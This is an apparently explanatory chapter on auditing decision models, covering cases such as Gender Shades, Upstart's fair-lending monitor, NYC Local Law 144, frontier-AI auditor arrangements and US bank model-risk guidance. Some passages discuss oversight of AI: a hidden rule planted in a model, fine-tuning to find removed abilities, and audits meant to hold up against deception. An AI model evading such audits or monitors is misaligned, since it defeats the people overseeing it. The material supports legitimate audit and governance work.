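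Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. This is a fair point about the alerts, since a lower alert level would have caught more cases but raised more false alarms. It doesn't explain the lower AUC, which doesn't depend on the alert level. The AUC could have been lower because the patients were different or because sepsis was defined differently, and outputs from one hospital can't show which. They also can't show how the model performs elsewhere. A hospital that wants to know has to repeat the test on its own patients, and a bank that bought a loan model from a vendor would have to do the same with its own customers.

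### Gender Shades

An auditor doesn't need the owner's cooperation to test a model that anyone can pay to use. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from 1,270 photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and labelled each by skin type.

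The three systems' overall accuracy ranged from 88% to 94%, which hid large differences between groups. They misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Analysing sex and skin type separately would have understated the problem, because the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women. Microsoft's system made no mistakes on the 385 lighter-skinned men. By the rule of three, its true error rate for similar photographs was probably below 0.8%.

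In a follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through new versions of the three systems and through two other systems.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

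The three companies named in the first audit all improved, while the two new ones did about as badly as the others had before. This is decent evidence that publishing results by name put pressure on the companies, though with only five companies it's hard to rule out other explanations. It is weaker evidence that the systems now work well on darker-skinned women in general, because the companies knew what kind of photograph to expect the second time, and official portraits are well lit and face the camera. An audit with blurred or sideways images could give quite different results.

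### The Apple Card

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's, even though they filed joint tax returns. Other couples had similar stories. New York's financial regulator investigated Goldman Sachs, the card's lender.

Spouses are a poor matched pair for testing whether a lender treats men and women alike. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) explains that the spouses typically had different credit scores. For example, only one might be named on the mortgage, or one might have several credit cards and the other just one. The department therefore analysed the bank's decisions on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, using regression to compare men and women with similar credit characteristics. It found similar outcomes and no evidence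 of unlawful discrimination, but it criticised the companies for poor customer service and for not keeping applicants informed about their credit terms.

This is a large study and a good answer to the accusation that the bank judged equally qualified women more harshly. It does not answer every question about disparity, because the result depends on which characteristics the analyst holds equal. Suppose the loan model approves 70% of applicants with a long credit history and 30% of those with a short one, whatever their ethnicity. If 75% of white applicants and 37.5% of Black applicants have long histories, the approval rates are again 60% and 45%. A regression that included credit history would find no gap between the two groups.

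That clears the bank only if the bank needs to rely so heavily on credit history. If another input predicted default just as well and disadvantaged fewer people, the adjusted figures would have hidden the best reason for changing the model. In the Apple Card case, a woman may have a thinner credit record because only her husband's name is on their mortgage. An analysis that compares her only with men whose records are equally thin does not measure that disadvantage.

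### Upstart and its monitor

For this reason, Relman Colfax did not adjust for creditworthiness when it measured disparities at Upstart. Upstart's software assesses and prices personal loans for partner banks, partly using information about applicants' education. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns that this could disadvantage people of colour, including those who attended historically Black colleges. Upstart agreed with the two groups to appoint Relman Colfax as a monitor, and gave the firm far more access than an output-based audit needs.

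The approval ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in early 2021 and again a year later, while the ratios for women and the other ethnic groups the monitor tested stayed above 0.90. The monitor found no single input that was a close proxy for race, but it could not rule out that the model combined inputs to form one. The cause of the gap therefore remained uncertain, even with access to the data.

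The monitor then looked for a less discriminatory model by retraining Upstart's model with different inputs and settings. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) focuses on two candidates. Model 2 narrowed the gap but was 4.8 points worse on Upstart's measure of error, which covers both default and early repayment. Model 4 brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90 but was 15.3 points worse on the same measure.

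The monitor and Upstart disagreed about whether a 4.8-point difference in error between the models mattered. The monitor tested the current model on five slices of data and estimated that its average error would typically vary by about 10 points from one set of slices to another. The monitor argued that Upstart had accepted that much uncertainty when it adopted the model, so an alternative within 10 points should count as good enough. Upstart runs both models on the same slices and compares their errors. If one slice contains unpredictable borrowers, both models do worse on it and the difference between them may hardly change. One model can therefore be reliably 4.8 points worse than another even if each model's error varies by 10 points.

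Upstart's method is statistically the better way to test whether one model is less accurate than another. But a real difference can still be too small to matter, and the monitor had some evidence for this. Model 2 was practically as good as the current model at predicting default alone. In a separate experiment with simpler models, a less discriminatory version was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. However, the monitor had used later data to choose which inputs to remove, which makes that experiment less convincing.

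The monitor also estimated the effects on business, assuming the current model's predictions were correct. With Model 2, 3.7% more applicants would accept loans, which would bring Upstart more fees, but its partners' expected profit would fall by 3.6%. With Model 4, 10.5% more would accept loans and partners' expected profit would fall by 12.2%. The current model appeared to overestimate default, and nobody knew how refused applicants would have repaid, so the true cost to partners may have been lower.

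By the time of the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart had adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations but still rejected this one. According to a release on its investor site, Upstart believes the monitor's approach would reduce accuracy unacceptably. Upstart said its own approach could reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. The monitor warned that if an alternative has to match the current model's accuracy exactly, lenders will rarely if ever adopt one. This seems right, because the lender has already chosen its current model for being the most accurate.

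The monitor's tolerance is also flawed because it depends on the amount of testing. With 15 slices instead of five, the monitor's calculation would shrink the tolerance from 10 points to about 5, although the partners' finances would be the same. Some lenders set a limit in advance, such as a 5% loss of performance, often the same one they use to decide when an ageing model needs rebuilding. A limit on lost profit would be better still, provided the parties agreed on it before seeing any candidates.

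Even if they had agreed, Upstart could not simply have switched to Model 2. It had updated its model before the monitor finished the analysis, so the monitor could only recommend that the company repeat the search on later versions.

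## How much access and independence an auditor needs

Access is what an auditor can examine, and independence is freedom from people with a stake in the result. Many auditors have only one of the two. At Upstart, Relman Colfax had enough access to retrain the company's model and enough independence to publish its disagreement with the company.

Suppose the bank's internal auditor can read every tree in the loan model and question everyone who built it, but reports to the head of lending, who sponsored the model and earns a bonus on loan volume. The auditor may well discover that the model treats one group badly, but the finding may go no further than the head of lending. A university researcher with no tie to the bank could publish the same finding that day, but has little to examine except accounts from people the bank refused. Outsiders can also reach wrong conclusions because they lack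 access, as ProPublica did when it inferred from COMPAS scores how the tool used race.

Neither property makes up for the other. Suppose 30% of models like this one have a serious fault. Let $d$ be the chance that the auditor detects a fault that exists, and $r$ the chance that a detected fault reaches the people who rely on the audit. If auditors never report faults that don't exist, the chance that a model has a fault although nobody has reported one is

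$$\frac{0.3\,(1-dr)}{0.3\,(1-dr)+0.7}$$

| Auditor | Detects a fault ($d$) | Reports it ($r$) | Chance of a fault if none reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider who reports to the sponsor | 90% | 10% | 28% |
| Outsider with no access | 20% | 95% | 26% |
| Auditor with access and independence | 90% | 95% | 6% |

The values for the detection rate $d$ and the reporting rate $r$ are invented, but the two rates are multiplied together, so if either is low, readers are almost as uncertain after the audit as they were before it.

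### Levels of access

| Access | What the auditor can examine | What this adds for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Decisions on applications that the auditor submits | Paired tests |
| Outputs with scores and logs | Predicted probabilities and records of past decisions | Smaller effects, and approval rates among real applicants |
| Model internals | The trees themselves, with permission to alter or retrain them | A search for rare or hidden rules |
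| Development records and staff | Training data, code, earlier test results and the people who made the choices | The reasons for choices such as the twelve-month target |

An auditor who sees the model's scores as well as its decisions can detect an effect with fewer pairs of applications. In the earlier paired test, 1,000 pairs gave a split of 40 to 10. With only 100 pairs, the auditor would expect about 4 to 1, which could easily be chance. If the bank also discloses the predicted probabilities, every pair is informative, even when the decision stays the same. Suppose changing the postcode raises the predicted risk by 1 percentage point on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points across applicants. The average over 100 pairs then has a standard error of 0.3 points, and the auditor would detect the effect about 90% of the time.

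*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls access to outputs black-box, access to the full internals white-box, and anything in between grey-box. It calls access to development records outside-the-box. The last term fits because access to records is separate from access to the model. An auditor could have the bank's whole project file and no way to run the model.

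Access to staff matters because documents can be unusable without someone to explain them. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo considers a million documents as useless to an auditor as none, and says that "these auditors need access to people, primarily."

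### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

The argument of Casper and colleagues runs roughly as follows:

1. A system has far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all, so tests can miss rare failures.
2. The results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of, and a developer who knows the tests can fix those cases and leave the underlying flaw.
3. Outputs don't reveal which component of a system produced them.
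4. Explanations computed from outputs alone are often unreliable.
5. Finding a fault from outputs gives little help in correcting it.
6. Access to internals and development records reduces all these problems.
7. Developers can give such access without much risk to their secrets.

They conclude that audits meant to provide more scrutiny need more access, and that every audit should disclose how much access the auditor had. They don't think access is enough, since auditors with bad incentives can still do bad audits.

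The premise about rare failures is the most convincing. A dishonest data scientist could add a tree to the loan model that approves anyone with a stated income of exactly $41,417. If an auditor submitted 30,000 applications with random whole-dollar incomes up to $200,000, the chance of including that income even once would be about 14%, and the auditor would then see a single odd approval. An auditor with access to the trees could list every income threshold and notice two that lie one dollar apart.

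An auditor who can see the model's internals can also establish claims about every possible applicant. If no tree's output falls when missed payments rise and everything else stays the same, the sum of the trees can't fall either. The auditor then knows that nobody can improve their score by missing a payment. Tests could establish this only for the applicants tested.

But many audit questions are about averages. An auditor who wants to know whether the bank approves Black applicants less often needs a representative sample of real applicants, and the number of possible applicants doesn't matter. Keeping the test cases secret also helps prevent developers from preparing for them.

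The point about components is correct, although an auditor can solve much of the problem with scores and logs, without access to the trees. A refusal might come from the loan model, a separate fraud filter or a loan officer who overrode both, and the auditor can see which from a log that records each step.

Access to the loan model's internals helps explain its decisions less than the argument implies. An auditor who has the trees can use TreeSHAP instead of KernelSHAP, which removes the sampling error, but Shapley values remain difficult to interpret. More ambitious methods exist for neural networks. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wonders whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. Outputs can show only that it didn't pander in the conversations tested. If a classifier trained on the chatbot's internal activity can't predict whether a user has claimed to be liberal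 or conservative, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot won't pander, though a more sophisticated classifier might succeed.

Outputs rarely show how to repair a model, as with the hospital risk score, but repair is normally the owner's job, and the owner already has full access. An auditor who designs the repair will be judging their own work at the next audit.

Most evidence that access to a model's internals makes testing more powerful comes from neural networks for images and text. An attacker with white-box access can compute how each small change to an image would affect the answer, and so find a failure much faster than by trial and error. This requires smooth gradients, which boosted trees don't have. Even for language models, Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks are competitive with white-box ones, but they expect the two kinds to find different failures.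 They also recommend fine-tuning the model, or training it a little further, to see whether a harmful ability that the developer tried to remove comes back.

The argument is therefore strong when an auditor has to say that a large neural network lacks something, such as a hidden rule or a dangerous ability. It is much weaker when an auditor is measuring how a lender's decisions affect different groups.

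### The case for auditing outputs

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recommends black-box access as the minimum for an audit. By querying the system, an auditor can see what it does, even on inputs that no customer has submitted, whereas a project file describes what the developers meant to build. The same test works on any type of model, so an auditor can use it on boosted trees one year and a neural network the next.

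Examining outputs also shows an auditor the decisions applicants receive, which depend on the cut-off, the fraud filter and any override as well as the model's score. An auditor who studied only the model's decision trees would never find out that loan officers overrule refusals more often for white applicants than for Black applicants with the same score.

For a purchased model, such as Epic's sepsis model, there may be no alternative, because few vendors would share their code with every customer who asked.

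Other people can also repeat an output-based audit, as Raji and Buolamwini did with *Gender Shades*. If an auditor has signed a confidentiality agreement to see a model's internals, readers mostly have to trust the auditor's account.

A model's outputs can reveal trade secrets, so the usual argument about protecting them needs a qualification. Suppose the bank used a generalized additive model with ten inputs, each with 50 possible values, and no interactions. An outsider who could see exact scores could recover every curve in the model with 491 applications. One would serve as a baseline, and the rest would test the other 49 values of each input. With far more queries, an outsider could also train a close imitation of a boosted-tree model. A lender that wants to protect its model should limit queries or round the scores, but either measure makes the audit less precise.

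The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues want auditors to see a model's internals and records as well as its outputs, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open the question of when an auditor needs more than the minimum access. For the loan model, decisions, scores and logs should be enough to measure disparities. The auditor would also need the trees to rule out a hidden rule, and the development records to find out why the bank chose to predict default within twelve months.

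### Secure access

An auditor can also examine a model's internals without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal ways of arranging this.

The technical option is an interface that lets the auditor run analyses on the model while its parameters stay on the owner's servers. The owner might first supply a mock version. For example, a bank could train a stand-in for its loan model on invented applicants, and the auditor would write and debug the tests on it. The bank would then run the finished tests on the real model and return the results, so no customer's records would leave the bank.

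When an auditor needs more freedom than an interface allows, they can work in a secure room on the owner's premises. International nuclear inspection relies on such visits, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Contracts add confidentiality terms and penalties, as in financial auditing. US financial auditors must also follow common standards and legal rules on conflicts of interest.

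Casper and colleagues think these safeguards could reduce the risk of a leak to about the level that developers already accept from their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire. This is plausible for the loan model. For the most valuable models, the interface is harder to design, because information that looks harmless can allow someone to reconstruct the parameters. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests. If the owner alone decides those disputes, it can cut off the auditor's access when the questions become awkward.

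Under any of these arrangements, the system that the auditor examines may differ from the one in use.

### Who chooses, who pays, who supplies the data and who publishes

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can pick a lenient one and replace a strict one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this matters in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants went on to pollute less.

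The researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. But auditors in both groups could measure the same chimneys, so a lack of access doesn't explain the false reports.

Internal auditors take a salary from the organisation they audit, which is one reason the Institute of Internal Auditors has their head report to the board.

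These protections can fail if the bank prepares the log of past decisions, because it could leave out records from the price-comparison site or from a bad month, accidentally or deliberately. To guard against this, the auditor can draw the sample directly from the bank's systems, or at least check that the number of records agrees with the lending totals in the bank's accounts.

Before starting an audit, the auditor should settle with the bank what it may withhold from publication, on what grounds, and who decides if they disagree. Otherwise, selective publication can mislead the public even when every report is accurate. Suppose 20 banks commission honest audits of their loan models and ten of the audits find serious faults. If each bank may decide whether to publish, the public may see only the ten clean reports and conclude that loan models are fine.

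### Local Law 144 in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits but leaves most of these choices to the companies. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days in advance. According to Langley (2026) in *NYC Local Law 144*, the penalty for a first violation is $500 and can be higher for later ones.

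The auditor works from the tool's outputs, computing adverse impact ratios by sex, by race and by combinations of the two, each compared with the most successful group. The city's rules exclude anyone who helped to build or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. These conditions are reasonable, but the employer still chooses the auditor, usually pays, and often supplies the data. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the law also lets the auditor decide what access and evidence an audit needs. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company sells auditing software, list the reliability of the data among the problems they met when automating these audits (*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, 2025).

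In *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

Most of the other employers may not have broken any law. The rules cover a tool only if it plays a large enough part in the decision, for example by counting for more than any other factor. Each employer judges whether its own tool meets that test. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance.

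Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. That could mean most hiring tools treat groups similarly. It could equally mean employers with worse results stopped using their tools or decided the law didn't apply to them. The law doesn't force an employer to abandon a tool with a low ratio, but publishing a low ratio raises the risk of a lawsuit.

The regulator, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, faced the same obstacle. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's enforcement. The department had found one case of non-compliance. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential cases that the department had missed. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk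 for employers* (2026), the review described enforcement as "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks. The department found it particularly hard to identify violations by employers that had disclosed nothing.

These 17 are potential violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate. Still, the difference between one and 17 suggests that much of the problem lay in how the department checked for violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. Better checking should catch employers that fail to publish, but it won't do much about those that exempt themselves unless the city can also inspect how they use their tools.

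### The White House accord

Developers of the most advanced AI models are now making similar promises, with less legal backing. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should have internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. This is close to the three lines of defence, with an outside firm in place of internal audit.

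The accord is voluntary and originally had no deadlines. On December 3 the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the external auditors by December 31, 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, adds that they committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. The board committees will "aim" to meet by the same date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

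The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, which is a little awkward. An auditor who arrives early can advise on the standards, but would then be assessing controls they had helped to design. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives this as an example of when readers should question an auditor's objectivity.

Desai mainly objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by a working auditor, adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The pollution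 auditors in Gujarat faced much the same pressure.

One way to fill the gap is to grade audits, which would let readers distinguish a two-week test of outputs from a year-long audit inside the company. The word "audited" does not make that distinction. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for companies that develop the most advanced models, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. The paper treats access and auditor independence as separate requirements, and considers alternatives to having the audited company pay. Grades could still mislead readers if a company advertised its level without saying what the auditor had left out.

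Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and believes evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Readers would also want to know what other business a consultancy does with the company it evaluates.

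This is much more access than an output-based audit needs. The terms of publication are less settled. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that evaluators should have the right to publish, while the company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose. That seems too strict, since a report that explained how to get past a model's safeguards could do real harm. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, made the better objection that companies will decide on redactions for political and commercial reasons. An outside arbiter who could read the full report would resolve much of that problem.

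Close access can make auditors less independent. Chiodo worries that evaluators who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become friends, and Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". US financial auditing partly addresses this by making the partner in charge of a company's audit hand over after five years. Because AI models change so fast, an AI developer's evaluators would probably have to rotate more often, and each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

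## How the checks map onto bank model risk management

Bank regulators addressed who should check a model, and with what authority, long before AI companies brought in outside evaluators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued guidance on validating models in 2000. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve expanded it to cover the development, use and governance of models. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers know by its reference number, SR 11-7, is no longer in force, but it shaped how large banks organise model risk management.

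### SR 11-7 and effective challenge

SR 11-7 centres on effective challenge, which the regulators say depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator of the loan model has good incentives if their pay doesn't depend on how many loans the bank makes. Competence means knowing both boosted trees and consumer lending well enough to notice, for example, that a new applicant can't have had a collections call. Influence means someone acts when the validator objects.

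In the earlier calculation about auditors, competence would raise the chance of detecting a fault, and good incentives would raise the chance of reporting it. Influence adds a third factor, the chance that the bank then corrects the fault. If the three chances are 90%, 95% and 50%, the bank corrects only 43% of its models' serious faults. The regulators suggested judging influence by actual cases in which validation had changed a model or its use. That is a sensible test, although a validator may have changed nothing because the bank's data scientists are very good.

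SR 11-7 was less strict about independence than its reputation suggests. It generally called for validators who were not responsible for developing or using the model and had no stake in whether it was judged valid. But developers and users could do some of the validation work if an independent person reviewed it critically and did further checks. The regulators wanted to judge independence "by actions and outcomes", and treated separate reporting lines as one way to support it.

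They also expected each bank to keep a model inventory, a list of every model in use, in development or recently retired. Each entry records the model's purpose, its inputs, any limits on its use, the people responsible and the dates of past and planned validations. If the entry for the loan model lists its purpose as consumer lending, an auditor can see that a manager who uses it to set small-business credit limits is misusing it. The inventory also shows which models depend on each other. If the bank's forecast of loan losses uses default probabilities from the loan model, an error in those probabilities will affect both.

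SR 11-7 divides roles in model risk management among "ownership, controls, and compliance", and does not use the phrase "three lines". Business units own models and are accountable for their use and performance. Control staff measure and limit the risk, manage independent validation and can restrict a model's use. Compliance means that both owners and control staff must follow the bank's policies. The guidance covers internal audit under a separate heading.

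In SR 11-7, the regulators left each bank to decide who holds which responsibilities. ValidMind's guide to SR 11-7 mistakenly credits it with "emphasizing the three lines of defense model". The mistake is easy to make because owners, control staff and internal auditors fit the first, second and third lines quite well.

### The guidance of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued shorter and looser guidance. The Federal Reserve published it as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, announced it to national banks. The bulletin also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models, the older guidance closest to the loan model.

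The new definition of a model covers only "complex" quantitative methods, a restriction that the 2011 definition did not have. A model made of several hundred boosted trees clearly qualifies. A short list of rules, such as Rudin's three-rule model of rearrest, is harder to classify because it comes from statistical analysis but few people would call it complex. If such models fall outside the definition, a bank could avoid the guidance by switching to a model that people can read, which might be a reasonable incentive. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI.

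The amount of checking a model needs depends largely on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model affects the bank's decisions, for example through the size of the loan portfolio it covers. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models that manage financial risk or help meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may only need to identify the model and monitor its performance and any increase in its materiality.

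If the loans average $10,000, the bank lends $800 million a year using the model. In the earlier recession example, where default rates doubled, an extra 4,800 borrowers defaulted. Their loans would total $48 million before subtracting repayments and recoveries, a material amount for most banks.

The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. A year's lending of $800 million is less than 3% of that, so a much smaller bank could easily run the loan model. The guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank if its models are numerous and complex enough to create significant risk. A bank that relies on boosted trees for all its consumer lending might meet that condition, but the regulators set no numerical threshold.

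The biggest change is that the guidance contains no enforceable standards, and non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Under an exception in a footnote, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from insufficient management of model risk.

The footnote changes what an examiner has to show. Suppose a bank launches the loan model without validating it. Under the 2011 guidance, an examiner could cite the missing validation as a departure from supervisors' expectations. Now the examiner has to argue that the omission was unsafe in itself or led to a breach of law. That will be easy after the bank has lost $48 million, but much harder before the loss, when an objection would do more good.

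SR 26-2 also drops several specific expectations. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, but under SR 26-2 the frequency depends on the model. The new guidance has no equivalent of SR 11-7's statements that banks should reject a model whose faults are too severe to fix and that control staff should have authority to restrict a model's use. It keeps effective challenge, including the standing to get a model changed, but each bank has to decide who can stop a model.

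The case for this flexibility is reasonable. A bank with three modellers can't set up a separate validation department, and the new guidance puts the rigour of a review ahead of the organisation chart, much as the old guidance judged independence by results. But the flexibility weakens the position of validators at banks where the lending department is powerful. In 2015 they could quote their regulator to a manager who wanted to ignore them, whereas now they mostly have to quote the bank's own policy, which that manager may have helped to write.

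### Three components of validation

Both versions of the guidance divide validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. These components are kinds of evidence, so the three checks are much more like them than like the three lines of defence.

Conceptual soundness concerns whether the model's design makes sense, including its data, assumptions and choice of inputs. Validators could compare the design of older models with economic theory, but no theory explains why the 200th tree in the loan model splits on income at a particular value. Here SR 26-2 suggests that measures of interpretability, or comparison with other models, may be more practical. A validator could therefore use the data scientists' explanations as evidence, but would also have to ask about things no explanation covers, such as whether default within twelve months is the right target.

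Outcomes analysis takes a long time for some models, so in 2011 regulators recommended using "early warning" measures in the meantime. A lender could use early arrears for this.

Ongoing monitoring covers the data feeds, the software and changes in customers or markets. SR 11-7 also included overrides, the cases where staff reject the model's recommendation. Suppose loan officers approve 500 applicants whom the model rated too risky, with an average predicted default risk of 26%. The bank should expect about 130 defaults. If only 60 occur, the officers are evidently using information about these applicants that the model lacks, and the bank should find out what it is.

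| Part of bank model risk management | Closest check | Who usually does it | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Explainability | Developers supply the evidence and validators review it | Also covers the data and the choice of target |
| Ongoing monitoring | Runtime monitoring | Owners, users or developers, with review by validators | Also covers misuse and overrides |
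| Outcomes analysis | Performance review, and some output-based audits | Credit-risk analysts and validators | An audit can test fairness without any outcomes |
| Independent validation before first use | None | Validators | The three checks include no independent step before launch |
| Assessment of the whole framework | None | Internal auditors | An output-based audit tests one model |

Output-based audit fits bank model risk management less well than the other checks. One of its main techniques, the paired test, is a form of sensitivity analysis, in which validators change an input and see how much the output changes. SR 11-7 placed this under conceptual soundness. But a comparison of approval rates between ethnic groups has no obvious place in either version of the US guidance, because the guidance is mostly about harm to the bank. At a US bank, compliance officers who know lending law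 would normally make this comparison, and model validators may never see it.

A more serious gap is that nobody independently validates the model before launch. By the first audit, six months after launch, the bank will have refused about 10,000 applicants. An auditor could do most of this work before launch. Paired tests and comparisons of the approval rates the model would have produced need only the finished model and some old applications. Only tests that depend on new applicants or their repayments have to wait.

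Datatron's scheme suggests that monitoring belongs to the second line, but in Britain the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) lets a model's owners, users or developers monitor its performance, while validators consider whether that monitoring is adequate. This is practical because the owners have the data and usually notice problems first. But US regulators warned in 2011 that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. The head of lending will soon hear about good customers the model refused, but has much less reason to complain if it approves too many people. The lending department can run the monitoring if risk staff approve the alarm levels and receive the alerts at the same time as the department does.

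Internal auditors have a different job from the auditors in the three checks. Under both US versions, they assess whether model risk management is rigorous and effective, without repeating the validation. Someone who runs paired tests on the loan model to see whether it disadvantages Black applicants is doing work closer to the second line's, even if their title is auditor.

The same test can belong to the second or third line, depending on its purpose. Internal auditors who repeat a validator's paired test to check the validator's work are assessing the framework, but if nobody else has tested the model, they are validating it. SR 11-7 barred internal audit staff who performed validation from assessing the overall framework, because they would have been judging their own work.

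### The loan model from proposal to retirement

A bank can arrange these responsibilities in several ways. The arrangement described here mostly follows SR 11-7 and the British principles, but adds some details for the loan model.

The head of consumer lending proposes the model and becomes its owner. The proposal states the model's purpose, which is to estimate the chance that a personal loan will default within twelve months. Risk staff enter the model in the inventory and assign it a tier based on its materiality and complexity. The tier determines how closely validators will examine the model. The owner has a motive to argue for a low tier, so validators later check the rating independently. At the proposal stage, the owner can drop the idea, and the head of model risk can refuse to register a model whose purpose is too vague to test.

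Data scientists then build the model, explain it and write documentation that would let a qualified person unfamiliar with the model reproduce the results. The British principles also call for comparison with challenger models where practicable. A generalized additive model would be an obvious challenger for the loan model, and including one would satisfy Rudin's milder rule. The data scientists also outline the tests for monitoring the model in use. They can stop the project themselves if the challenger performs just as well.

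Validators from the risk department look for faults in the result. If they discover the leaked collections calls, they should recommend rejecting the model. A narrower fault may only require restricting its use. For example, if the model is unreliable for the 500 applicants a year with foreign income, the bank could send those applications, about two each working day, to a loan officer and use the model for everyone else.

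In Britain, validators recommend whether to approve a model, and a separate authority decides. At this bank, that authority is a committee under the chief risk officer. Validators therefore can't veto the model on their own, but they need access to the board or its committees in case the approvers ignore them. If the head of lending chaired the approval committee, even validators with all the expertise they needed could have no influence.

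Engineers install the approved version. Before it makes any decisions, they could run 1,000 old applications through both the validated copy and the live system and compare the scores. If the scores differ, they delay the launch. They also lock the code so that every change requires permission and is recorded.

Once the model is live, the owner is accountable for its performance, and the engineers run the daily checks and can briefly switch to a fallback model. The head of model risk can restrict the model to certain applicants, and the committee can withdraw it. The bank should validate and approve the fallback in advance, or it may replace a failing model with an untested one.

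Small changes from retraining can add up. Suppose the bank's policy requires a new validation whenever an update moves the average predicted risk by at least one percentage point. Four quarterly updates of 0.3 points each would move it by 1.2 points without triggering the rule. The policy should compare each update with the last version the validators examined, not with the previous version.

Internal auditors examine the loan model as part of a sample of models. They check that its inventory entry is correct, that it was validated before launch, and that the applications with foreign income went to a loan officer. If 40 of the 500 went through the model anyway, the auditors report to the board that the bank isn't enforcing its restrictions. The board can order managers to switch the model off, but the auditors don't do so themselves.

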